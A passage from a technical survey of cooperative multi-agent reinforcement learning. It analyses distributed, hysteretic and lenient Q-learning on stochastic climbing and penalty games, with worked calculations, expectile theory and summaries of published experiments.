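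The policies also become optimal before the values finish converging. Once the highest value in a state exceeds the true value of every suboptimal joint action, the joint action that raised it must be optimal.

Separate agents generally need a shared tie-breaking convention or random seed, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Here the order of discoveries is that convention, so all agents must see the same rewards and update on the same steps. Suppose the column agent misses the reward in round 3. It first records a 10 in round 4, for action a, and settles on a while the row agent stays with c. Later rounds of (c, c) only raise the column agent's value for c to match its value for a, so the pair keeps playing (c, a) and losing 10 every time. If one agent restarts with an empty table, the others should restart too.

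### Chance as one more teammate

The first part of the proof does not require a deterministic game. Even with random rewards, each agent's table matches the observer's and the agents switch policies together, as long as they all receive the same reward. The second part fails when rewards are random, because a single lucky target can exceed the true average and no later backup can lower the entry. Distributed Q-learning agents in a noisy game therefore tend to coordinate perfectly on the wrong joint action.

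Given enough exploration, the values tend to

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}}\;\max_{(r,s')}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u)\right],$$

where the inner maximum runs over every reward and next state that can follow the joint action, however unlikely. The agent in effect treats chance as another teammate that will eventually learn to cooperate.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 10 and a risky one that gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Once the agent has received the 100, it values the risky action at 100 and prefers it for good, losing an average of 9 points a round. The chance of having received the 100 is 50% after 69 tries and $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, after 300. Longer training thus makes the error more likely, and a short test can easily miss it. If the agent tries the risky action in one round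 in twenty, it makes about 50 tries in 1,000 rounds, and the error appears in only 39% of runs. An ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 can make the same error, but much more briefly. If it values the risky action at 1, receiving the 100 raises that value to 10.9, and one more unsuccessful try lowers it to 9.8, below the value of the safe action.

In longer tasks the errors add up. Suppose that every step pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the agents do, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A step that pays 0 gives a target of $0.9Q$, which is lower than $Q$, so the agent ignores it. A step that pays 1 raises the value to $1 + 0.9Q$. After $n$ such steps, starting from zero, the value is

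$$10\,(1 - 0.9^n),$$

which passes the true value at the seventh and tends to 10. It reaches 9 after 22 of them, or about 44 steps in all. The agent has almost certainly never seen 22 payments in a row, which happens about once in four million attempts, but each backup adds one more lucky step to a value already made of lucky steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 50 and the learned value tends to 100.

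Some noise leaves the agents' choices unchanged. If chance adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from every reward with the same odds, all the recorded values end up too high by the same amount and keep the same ranking. The rule fails when the joint action with the highest possible return is not the one with the highest average return. Noise with no upper limit causes another problem, because the recorded value then depends on how often the agent has tried an action. With normally distributed noise, the highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. The action that the current policy favours gets the most tries, so its recorded value is the most inflated.

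When transitions are random, luck can determine which joint action the agents choose. In Wei and Luke's game with random transitions, (a, a) reaches the good state half of the time and four other joint actions reach it less often, but all five end up with the same value. Once the agents have learned the good state's value, they settle on the next joint action that reaches it. If they explore uniformly at random, that joint action is (a, a) in only 28% of runs.

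Information hidden from the agents has the same effect as chance. Suppose a state comes in two versions that look identical and are equally common, and an action gives a reward of 20 in one and 0 in the other. The agents will value the action at 20 and prefer it to one that always gives 12, even though it averages only 10. So a simulator that uses no random numbers may still not count as deterministic for this purpose.

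Riedmiller and colleagues wrote in 2001 that an extension to stochastic domains was under development. Lauer and Riedmiller then presented a different method in *Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2004). It avoids the problem by letting agents tell joint actions apart without seeing them.

### The stochastic climbing games

The standard tests for this weakness are two variants of the climbing game from Kapetanakis and Kudenko's *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2002). The partially stochastic version changes only the payoff for (b, b), which is either 14 or 0. In the fully stochastic version, every joint action has two equally likely payoffs. Wei and Luke list them as follows.

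| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| Row plays b | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| Row plays c | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

The average of each cell equals the payoff in the original climbing game, so (a, a) is still best, at 11. Published experiments use different versions of this table, so it helps to check which one was used when comparing results. *A study of FMQ heuristic* gives the bottom row as 8 or −8, 12 or 0, and 10 or 0. This raises the average for (c, b) from 0 to 6 and makes c more attractive to a row agent that averages its payoffs.

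In the fully stochastic version too, an agent that keeps its best outcome ranks b first. For the row agent, the numbers are these.

| Row agent's action | Highest average payoff | Highest single payoff, partially stochastic | Highest single payoff, fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **11** | 11 | 12 |
| b | 7 | **14** | **14** |
| c | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The column agent also values b most, so both agents settle on (b, b) and average 7 a round instead of 11. The zeros that (b, b) gives half of the time don't correct these values, because each agent ignores them along with the low rewards it gets for b when its partner plays something else, which look the same to it. Ignoring low rewards also keeps the −30s from reducing the value of action a. A rule that uses only the agent's own action and reward cannot discard one kind of bad result and keep the other without further information, such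 as how often each result occurs.

A single reward of 14 is enough to cause the mistake. If both agents explore at random, they receive it on average once in 18 rounds, so the chance of getting through 100 rounds without it is 0.3%. Less exploration delays the mistake. If the agents have already settled on (a, a) and explore with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they play (b, b) on average once in 900 rounds and receive the 14 once in 1,800, so they have about a 6% chance of avoiding it for 5,000 rounds. Matignon and colleagues found that 7% of trials of that length ended on the best joint action.

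The exploration rates that Wei and Luke chose after tuning the algorithm for each game fit this explanation. They used 0.1 for the original climbing game, 0.01 for the fully stochastic version and 0 for the partially stochastic one. Lowering exploration is a poor remedy, though, because it also makes the agents less likely to find (a, a).

### Values that start too high or become outdated

A rule that never lowers a value cannot correct a starting value that is too high. If every value in the climbing game starts at 20, no reward exceeds 20, so all actions stay tied and the agents keep their arbitrary first policies.

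The mistake is easy to make in tasks that penalize each step. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 until the team reaches a goal, and the table starts at zero, as most tables do. The first target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and every later target is also below 0, so the agents learn nothing. The lowest possible return is always a safe starting value. When rewards never fall below $r_{\min}$ and the task has no end, that value is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, or −10 in this example.

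Wei and Luke describe an alternative for their own algorithm when the lowest reward is unknown. The agent marks each action as untried and uses the first result as the action's starting value. If it hasn't yet tried every action in the next state, it leaves out that state's value and records only the immediate reward. Their algorithm can correct the resulting errors later because it gradually begins to accept lower targets. The shortcut is unsafe in distributed Q-learning, which never lowers a value. An action whose true value is −5 could permanently keep a first value of −1 because the agent left out later negative rewards.

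Outdated values cause the same trouble when the task changes. If the reward for (a, a) falls from 11 to 3, the agents still value a at 11 and keep playing it, even though (b, b) would now give them 7. If the reward for (c, c) rises to 20, both agents switch to c the first time they play (c, c). The rule therefore adapts to increases in reward but not to decreases. A designer can watch for a lasting gap between the predicted and realised return and reset the tables when one appears, provided that all agents reset at the same time.

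A change of teammate can do as much damage. Suppose a fixed controller that always plays b replaces the column agent. The row agent could earn 7 by also playing b, but it keeps playing a because its recorded value for a is 11, and it loses 30 every round. The rule therefore suits a team whose members all train with it and are not replaced.

### Trouble with function approximation

Cassano and Sayed (2020), in *Logical Team Q-learning*, state that distributed Q-learning diverges when a function approximator, such as a neural network, replaces the table. A network uses the same weights for many estimates, so raising one can also raise others that were already correct, which doesn't happen in a table. The agent then discards the lower targets that would have brought those estimates back down.

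A small example shows the effect. Suppose every reward is 0, so all true values are 0. State 1 leads to state 2, where the episode ends. A model with a single weight $w$ estimates the value of state 1 as $w$ and that of state 2 as $2w$. With $w = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the target in state 1 is 0.18, above the estimate of 0.1, so the agent raises $w$. In state 2 the target is 0, below the estimate of 0.2, so the agent leaves $w$ unchanged. At a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to state 1 multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and after 100 visits $w$ is about 220. An ordinary Q-learner also raises $w$ in state 1, but in state 2 it multiplies $w$ by 0.6, so the weight shrinks towards zero.

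Starting with $w$ below zero would avoid the problem in this example, because the agent would then approach 0 from below. But if a network starts with random weights, some of its estimates will be too high from the start, and noise in its later estimates adds to the problem. A version for networks therefore has to let bad outcomes lower the estimates at least a little.

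## Learning more slowly from bad outcomes: hysteretic Q-learning

Hysteretic Q-learning lets bad outcomes lower a value, but more slowly than good outcomes raise it. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat reasoned in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007) that an agent can be penalized for a good action because a teammate chose badly, so a penalty should count for less when the action has done well before. But agents that ignore penalties altogether cannot choose between several best joint actions unless they also follow a policy rule like the one in distributed Q-learning.

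The agent computes the usual error, the difference between the target and the current value, and then uses one of two learning rates:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_u Q_i(s',u) - Q_i(s,a_i), \qquad Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and their ratio, $k = \alpha/\beta$, is the optimism ratio. (From here on, $k$ no longer means the penalty in the penalty game.) Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and the value of action a in the climbing game starts at 0. If the partner plays b once and then a three times, the value changes to −0.3, 0.83, 1.85 and then 2.76. The ordinary Q-learner in the earlier example ended at 0.79.

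The rule is ordinary Q-learning when $\beta = \alpha$ and never lowers a value when $\beta = 0$. As Amato points out, it becomes the distributed Q-learning update only if $\alpha$ also approaches 1, because a smaller $\alpha$ moves the value only part of the way to a new best result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a value that starts at 0 gets within 10% of 11 after 22 rewards of 11.

### Where a value settles

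Suppose the partner's policy is fixed and the game has one state. The reward for an action is then a random draw from a fixed distribution. If the steps are small, the value drifts until the expected increase equals the expected decrease:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(r-Q,0)\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Q-r,0)\right].$$

The left side is $\alpha$ times the mean excess of the rewards over the value, where rewards below the value count as zero excess. The right side is $\beta$ times the mean shortfall below the value. Only the ratio $k$ affects the solution, which statisticians call an expectile. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that learning with unequal rates converges to the expectile when rewards are bounded and drawn independently from one distribution. Both rates must shrink over time, slowly enough that each rate's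 sum over all updates is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.

An expectile is also the average reward after multiplying the probability of every reward above the expectile by $k$ and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Against a uniformly random partner, action a in the climbing game yields 11, −30 and 0 equally often. With $k = 10$ the weights are 10, 1 and 1, so the value is (110 − 30)/12 = 6.67. The agent values a as if its partner played a 83% of the time. For action b, the row agent gives the extra weight to 7 and 6, as if its partner favoured b and c. The agent therefore assumes different partner behaviour for each action, weighted towards the responses that suit that action.

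*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) describes how expectiles behave between the two extremes. An expectile equals the mean when good and bad outcomes have equal weight. As the weight on good outcomes grows, the expectile never falls, and it approaches the highest possible outcome. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every expectile, and doubling every reward doubles every expectile. In a one-state game, a designer can therefore change the units of the reward without changing $k$.

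### Which ratios favour the best joint action

For the row agent and a uniformly random partner, the balance for actions a and c is

$$k(11-Q) = (Q+30) + Q, \qquad k(5-Q) = 2Q,$$

so a settles at $(11k-30)/(k+2)$ once $k$ is at least 2.73, and c at $5k/(k+2)$. Action a overtakes c when $11k - 30 > 5k$, which means $k > 5$. It has already overtaken b, at about 4.2. For the column agent, c yields 0, 6 and 5 and settles at $(6k+5)/(k+2)$ once $k$ is at least 5, so a overtakes it only when $k > 7$.

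The partially stochastic game, in which (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, adds an upper limit. The table shows the settled values in both games.

| Agent and action | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row, a | −6.33 | **6.67** | 8.64 |
| Row, b | −5.67 | 4.76 | 5.61 |
| Row, b, if (b, b) pays 14 or 0 | −5.67 | 6.13 | **9.28** |
| Row, c | **1.67** | 4.17 | 4.55 |
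| Column, a | −6.33 | **6.67** | 8.64 |
| Column, b | −7.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| Column, b, if (b, b) pays 14 or 0 | −7.67 | 5.33 | **8.80** |
| Column, c | **3.67** | 5.42 | 5.68 |

(The bold figures at k = 20 are the highest in the partially stochastic game. In the original game, a is still highest there.)

With the random payoff, b overtakes a at about $k = 13.7$ for the row agent and 18.5 for the column agent. The row agent's lower limit also rises, from 5 to about 6.3, but the column agent's limit of 7 is still higher. Both agents therefore rank a first only when $k$ is between 7 and about 13.7.

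Just outside this range, the two agents favour mismatched actions, which can earn less than ordinary Q-learning does. In the original game with $k = 6$, the row agent favours a and the column agent favours c, for a reward of 0 instead of the 5 that ordinary learners get from (c, c). In the partially stochastic game with $k = 16$, the row agent favours b and the column agent favours a, for a reward of −30. Agents that keep learning would move away from these combinations, but performance may not improve steadily as $k$ rises.

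In the fully stochastic climbing game, with the payoffs that Wei and Luke list, no ratio makes either agent rank a first against a uniformly random partner. The row agent's best rewards for b are 14 and 12, compared with 12 and 10 for a, and both actions carry the same risk of −65. At low ratios it values c most, and by the time a has overtaken c, b is ahead of both. The column agent values c above a at every ratio. With $k = 10$ and a partner that splits its other moves equally, the row agent ranks a first only if the partner plays a more than about 38% of the time, and the column agent does so only if the partner plays a more than about 49% of the time.

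### How a changing partner moves the range

The partner is learning too, so it doesn't stay uniformly random. The next table shows the range for different probabilities that the partner plays a, again with the remaining probability split equally between b and c.

| Partner plays a | Original game | Partially stochastic game |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | k above 16.6 | none |
| 33.3% | k above 7 | 7 to 13.7 |
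| 40% | k above 4.8 | 4.8 to 28.7 |
| 50% | k above 2.7 | 2.7 to 52 |

As the partner plays a more often, the range widens at both ends, so early success makes further success easier. The range narrows just as quickly when the partner moves away from a. In the partially stochastic game, it disappears once the partner's probability of playing a falls below about 31.6%, which is only slightly below the uniform rate.

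The agents' history therefore matters as much as the ratio. Suppose they have settled on (b, b) in the original game and explore with ε = 0.1. The partner plays b 93% of the time, and with $k = 10$ the row agent's value for a is about −15. The row agent would need a ratio of about 260 to rank a above b. A ratio of 10 helps agents find (a, a) when they start by exploring broadly, but it is unlikely to get them out of a poorer joint action they have already learned. Conversely, agents that have settled on (a, a) could stay there with ordinary backups. Amato mentions the possibility of moving $\beta$ towards $\alpha$ during training, which would limit the optimism to the period when teammates explore most.

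The size of the rates matters as well as their ratio, because the value keeps fluctuating if the rates stay constant. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the value of a fluctuates around 6.67 with a standard deviation of about 1.2. For the column agent, a leads c by only 1.25, so the order may well be reversed at any given moment. Dividing both rates by ten reduces the standard deviation to about 0.4, but the value takes ten times as long to settle.

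Higher ratios also need more data. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) gives an upper bound on the squared error of an expectile estimated from a batch of independent samples. For a given spread of outcomes around the expectile, the bound grows with $k^2$, so getting the same guarantee with $k = 10$ as with an ordinary average could take 100 times as many samples. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

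### Luck and outdated values

The slow decrease lets a hysteretic agent recover from a lucky result, which a distributed Q-learner cannot do. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 10 and a risky action that gives 100 with probability 0.01, the risky action's value settles at $100k/(k+99)$. With $k = 10$ this is 9.17, far above the true average of 1 but still below 10, so the agent prefers the safe action. Above $k = 11$ it prefers the risky one. Even below that limit, recovery is slow. After a lucky 100 raises the value from 1 to 10.9, it takes nine failures at $\beta = 0.01$ to fall below 10, compared with one for an ordinary learner.

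Hysteretic Q-learning also corrects outdated values eventually. If the reward for (a, a) falls from 11 to 3, an agent that has settled on a needs 69 plays at $\beta = 0.01$ before its value for a drops below 7, compared with seven plays for an ordinary learner. The same updates correct starting values that are too high.

Over several steps, however, the optimism accumulates. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) proves that, for a fixed policy, a Q-learning update with unequal weights converges to a nested expectile, in which the value of each step is an expectile of the reward plus the discounted value of the next. Consider again a task where every step pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. The expectile of a single payment is $k/(k+1)$, so the value with a discount factor of 0.9 settles at

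$$\frac{1}{1-0.9}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With $k = 10$ this is 9.1, while the true value is 5 and distributed Q-learning tends to 10. So a ratio that is comfortably high enough for the climbing game removes less than a fifth of the overestimation here. Reducing $k$ to 2 would lower the value to 6.7, but that ratio is too low for the agents to find (a, a) in the climbing game from random play.

### The 2007 experiments

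Matignon and colleagues ran the climbing game and the penalty game, with a penalty of −100, for 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds each. All values started at 0. The agents used $\alpha = 0.1$, and the hysteretic agents also used $\beta = 0.01$. They chose actions by Boltzmann exploration, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. The temperature $T$ started at 5,000 and fell by 1% each round, reaching 10 after about 620 rounds, so the agents' choices were nearly uniformly random at first and almost always greedy for most of the trial. A trial counted as a success if its last joint action was optimal.

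| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Distributed Q-learning, without its policy rule | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The FMQ heuristic, which tracks how often each action produces its best reward, did equally well (99.8% and 99.9%) but has to store more numbers per action.

The climbing-game results agree with the calculation above, since a ratio of 10 is high enough for both agents. The 50.6% in the penalty game is a poor measure of distributed Q-learning as Lauer and Riedmiller designed it, because the 2007 version left out the policy rule that breaks ties.

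Hysteretic Q-learners do better in the penalty game than the uniform-partner calculation predicts. With $k = 10$, a and c both settle at 0 against a random partner and b at 1.67, so the agents should end up at (b, b). But if the partner happens to play a with probability 0.4 and b and c with probability 0.3 each, the value of a rises to 2.17 and that of b falls slightly to 1.62. A small, accidental preference for a can then reinforce itself as the temperature falls. Ordinary Q-learners must benefit from the same process, because they succeeded in 64% of trials even though a averages −30 against a random partner. The range of $k$ is therefore a guide to where the agents start, but their joint behaviour during cooling can still change the outcome.

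Two further tasks had several states. In the first, two robots held the ends of a table and had to keep a ball in its centre. Each robot chose among 15 heights, and the team received up to 1 per step for keeping the ball central and slow. Over 5,000 trials, averaged across 20 runs, hysteretic Q-learning with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$ reached the same performance as a central learner that chose both heights. Ordinary Q-learning was only slightly worse, and distributed Q-learning improved very slowly. Only the difference between the two heights affects the ball, so the 225 joint actions produce 29 different tilts. Many joint actions are therefore equally good, which may explain why distributed Q-learning, where agents keep only their best outcomes, improved so slowly.

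The second was a pursuit task on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. To capture a randomly moving prey, both predators had to be next to it, and one had to move onto it while the other stayed put. Each predator received a reward of 37.5 for a capture, and there was a penalty of 25 for an attack without support and 10 for a collision. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, hysteretic Q-learning again matched the central learner, though each predator's table was only one-fifth the size of the central learner's. Distributed Q-learning did less well, and ordinary Q-learning did worst, with policies that kept oscillating.

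Ignoring later rewards, attacking has a positive average reward only if the other predator gives support more than 40% of the time. A hysteretic agent with $k = 10$ learns a positive value for attacking when support comes more than 6.25% of the time. The predators therefore keep trying to attack while they are still learning to support each other, which is why the ratio mattered here.

In a harder version, four predators on a 7 × 7 grid saw only the rough direction and distance of the others. Hysteretic agents levelled off at 115 captures per 1,000 steps after about five million steps, well ahead of distributed Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learners had learned nothing useful after ten million steps. These results are weaker evidence for teams with a shared reward, because each predator received its own reward based on what it could see.

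All of these experiments used a ratio of 9 or 10. Matignon and colleagues left the influence of the two rates to future work, and neither matrix game had random payoffs, so the experiments do not test the upper limit on $k$. Later comparisons do include stochastic games.

### Optimism as risk-seeking

An agent that gives good outcomes extra weight resembles a risk-seeking one, and researchers had studied risk preferences in single-agent learning before hysteretic Q-learning appeared. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) changed how the learner responds to each error $\delta$ and left the returns unchanged, as the hysteretic update also does. The classical method instead applies an exponential function to the whole return, an approach they considered hard to turn into a model-free learning algorithm.

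*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* returns to the exponential approach for cooperative teams. It evaluates the team's current policy $\pi$ by imagining a better joint policy and subtracting a penalty for how far that policy departs from $\pi$. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, divided by a risk parameter $\eta$, the best imagined policy gives an exponential average:

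$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,\mathbf{a})}, \qquad Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,V(s').$$

These two formulas form the Bellman equation, which defines each state's value in terms of the values of the states that follow. As $\eta$ approaches 0, the first formula becomes the ordinary average over actions, and as $\eta$ grows, it approaches the maximum. The overestimation disappears as the agents stop randomising, because when every policy is deterministic there is only one joint action to average over and the optimistic value equals the true return.

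The paper describes unequal learning rates as a heuristic without a theoretical basis, but the expectile provides one quite similar to that of the exponential rule. Bellini and colleagues show that an expectile with $k$ above 1 is the highest average obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no outcome's weight is multiplied by more than $k$ times as much as another's. Both rules thus compute values as if behaviour were more favourable, but the hysteretic rule limits how favourable it can be, while the exponential rule subtracts a penalty for it.

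In the climbing game with a uniformly random partner, action $a$ has the highest exponential average for the row agent when $\eta$ exceeds about 0.08, and for the column agent when $\eta$ exceeds about 0.125. Unlike $k$, these thresholds depend on the units of the reward, so doubling all rewards halves the thresholds.

The Bellman equation is optimistic about actions but takes an ordinary average over next states, so it keeps teammates' choices apart from chance. An independent learner cannot do this directly, so the decentralised version has each agent estimate the exponential of its values from samples. Apart from a constant factor, it uses

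$$G_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[e^{\eta r} Z(s')^{\gamma}\right], \qquad Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a_i}\left[G_i(s,a_i)\right],$$

where $Z(s) = e^{\eta V(s)}$. The agent nudges $G_i$ towards $e^{\eta r}Z(s')^\gamma$ after each step, nudges $Z(s)$ towards $G_i$, and prefers actions with a high $G_i$. The published recursion divides $G_i$ by $\eta$ but does not multiply by $\eta$ again when it computes $Z$. In a task without end this changes all values by the same factor, but when episodes end it adds a constant for every remaining step, so an implementation should restore the missing factor.

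This version is valid only if transitions are deterministic. Suppose a joint action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal chance. Ignoring discounting, the Bellman equation values the next step at 5. A learner that takes the exponential of each sample before averaging gets 8.6 with $\eta = 0.5$, because it treats lucky transitions the same way as good actions by its teammates. Random rewards have the same effect. In the partially stochastic climbing game, the row agent would value b above a at every positive $\eta$ against a uniformly random partner, whereas the hysteretic rule has a range of ratios that work.

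The first experiment uses a small grid game in which the program computed all values exactly. Two agents each move around a ring of four positions, and the best outcome is for both to be at position 2. If one moves to a neighbouring position, the team loses 10. Position 4 gives a lower reward but is safer. Agents that used ordinary averages spent most of their time at position 4, while optimistic agents spent most of theirs at position 2.

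The second experiment used the ball-balancing task and had to learn from samples. The table gives the final returns over ten random seeds.

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, η = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Exponential average, η = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Exponential average, η = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

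The order matches the theory, but the spreads overlap. The best exponential setting leads hysteretic Q-learning by 1.3, about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, and hysteretic Q-learning leads ordinary Q-learning by only 0.8, about half a standard error. The fall in the standard deviation from 4.1 to 1.6 suggests that optimism may make results more consistent. The paper concludes that $\eta$ needs little tuning because different values give similar results. But ordinary Q-learning comes within about 1.2% of the best return, so the amount of optimism may simply make little difference in this task.

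## Forgiving bad outcomes early in training: lenient learning

Agents need much more optimism at the start of training than at the end, so a fixed optimism ratio does not suit both stages. In the climbing game, the ratio needed to favour action a falls from 7 with a random partner to 2.7 once the partner chooses that action half the time. The harm from optimism does not shrink in the same way, because random rewards inflate the values for as long as good outcomes get extra weight. A lenient learner therefore ignores most bad outcomes early in training and accepts nearly all of them later.

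### From coevolution to Q-learning

The idea of lenient learning comes from cooperative coevolution, an evolutionary method that scores each candidate action by the highest reward it earns across several partner actions. Trying more partner actions makes the score more reliable but takes more trials.

Panait and colleagues noticed that extra trials help most at the start. While the partner's choices are widely spread, the best of 20 rewards shows much more clearly how good an action is than the best of five. Once the choices cluster, the two scores are nearly the same. They therefore tried ten partner actions per candidate for the first five generations and two after that. In their two-peak game, where the best possible reward is 1,050, runs ended at an average of 1,047, compared with 1,042 for the best fixed number of partner actions with the same total number of trials. The schedule also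 beat every fixed number on two of four other test functions and all but one on a third. On the fourth, which has many small peaks, they could not tell the methods apart.

In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008) later modelled coevolution and Q-learning with the same kind of differential equations. According to the paper, the degree of lenience matters far more to a team's success than which of these algorithms it uses. *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) shows that coevolution reaches the global optimum given suitable settings and enough resources.

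Panait, Sullivan and Luke had already brought lenience to reinforcement learning in a two-page paper in 2006. Their algorithm, LMRL (lenient multiagent reinforcement learning), gives each action a temperature $T$ that starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent plays that action. A reward at least as high as the current value always counts. A lower one counts with probability $0.01 + 2.5^{-2T}$, which stays near 1% until the temperature drops below about 3. (The text of the longer version describes the 0.01 as a chance of ignoring low rewards, but in the pseudocode it is a chance of accepting them.)

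Keeping a separate temperature for each action helps in the fully stochastic climbing game. In one run that Panait and colleagues plotted, both agents first came to value action b at 14 and played it constantly. This lowered b's temperature, so the agents began to accept its bad rewards and its value fell. They had played action a less often, so its temperature was still high and it kept its high value, and both agents switched to it. Across all runs of 7,500 rounds, the agents ended on (a, a) 93.5% of the time.

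No single optimism ratio makes the row agent rank action a first in this game against a uniformly random partner, but using different ratios for different actions can. With $k = 50$ for a, the value of a settles at 10, and the value of b is below 10 when b's ratio is less than about 17.

A simpler version of lenient Q-learning collects κ rewards for an action and updates its value with the highest. In the original climbing game, three rewards are enough for both agents to rank a first against a random partner, because the highest of three averages 6.63 for a and at most 5.52 for any other action of either agent. But in the partially stochastic game, the row agent ranks b above a at every κ, so a constant κ cannot solve the game from random play.

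Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2011), in *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning*, found a further problem with this version. The theory behind it assumes that the agent updates all its actions equally often, but a Q-learner updates only the action it plays. In a game with a risky joint action worth 1 and a safe action worth two-thirds, the agents' behaviour didn't match the theory and depended on their initial values. When the agents divided the learning rate by the probability of choosing the action, their behaviour matched the theory whether the initial values were low, medium or high. The learning rate must then be very small, because an action chosen 1% of the time gets a step 100 times as large.

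### The LMRL2 algorithm

Wei and Luke extended LMRL to games with several states. In their version, LMRL2, every state–action pair has a value $Q(s,a)$, which starts at the lowest possible reward, and a temperature $T(s,a)$, which starts at 50. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent computes $\bar T(s)$, the mean temperature of its actions in the current state.
2. If $\bar T(s)$ is below 2, the agent plays the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. Otherwise it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/(\omega \bar T(s))}$, where $\omega$ is normally 1.
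3. It receives $r$, observes $s'$ and computes the usual target, $r + \gamma \max_u Q(s',u)$.
4. If the target is at least as high as $Q(s,a)$, the agent moves the value towards it with a learning rate of 0.1. If the target is lower, the agent makes the same update only with probability $1 - e^{-1/(\theta T(s,a))}$.
5. It cools the action it played and mixes in some of the next state's temperature, with $\tau = 0.1$:

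$$T(s,a) \leftarrow 0.995\left[(1-\tau)\,T(s,a) + \tau\,\bar T(s')\right]$$

If $s'$ ends the episode, the agent only multiplies the temperature by 0.995.

The parameter $\theta$ sets how long lenience lasts. The table shows the default schedule when no temperature comes back from later states.

| Temperature | Plays of the action | Chance of accepting a worse outcome, θ = 1 | Equivalent k | The same chance, θ = 10 |
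|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2% | 50 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 320 | 10% | 10.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 640 | 39% | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1,100 | 99% | 1.01 | 39% |

Accepting a worse outcome with probability $p$ lowers a value by the same amount on average as multiplying the learning rate by $p$ every time, as hysteretic Q-learning does with $k = 1/p$. The lenient agent's decreases are rarer but larger. If the value of action a is 11 and the agent receives −30, a hysteretic agent with $k = 50$ lowers the value by 0.08. The equivalent lenient agent lowers it by 4.1 one time in 50 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

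Multiplying $\theta$ by ten delays each level of acceptance by about 460 plays. With $\theta = 1$, the equivalent $k$ drops below 7 after about 410 plays of each action, when the temperature is still 6.5 and the agents choose almost at random, so lenience fades before the partner has begun to favour a. This may be why Wei and Luke tuned $\theta$ so much higher for these games: $10^7$ for the climbing game, 1,000 for the partially stochastic version and 10 for the fully stochastic one. They kept the default for the penalty game. In most of their games, they changed no parameter other than $\theta$.

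The lower limit of 2 applies only to the choice of action, and the temperature itself must keep falling. If the temperature also stopped at 2 in the update, with $\theta = 10$, the equivalent $k$ would stay at about 20. Agents that always played (b, b) in the partially stochastic game would then value it at 13.3 indefinitely, above the 11 for (a, a).

Two remarks by Wei and Luke could mislead someone implementing these rules. They say that a higher $\theta$ makes the agent more likely to accept bad outcomes at the start, but under their formula it makes the agent less likely to do so. They also say that hysteretic Q-learning more or less becomes ordinary Q-learning when $\beta = 0$, but the condition should be $\beta = \alpha$.

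Researchers have extended temperature-based lenience beyond small Q-tables. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, 2017) describes its use with deep Q-networks, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists traffic signal control among the applications of lenient Q-learning.

### Starting values and early states

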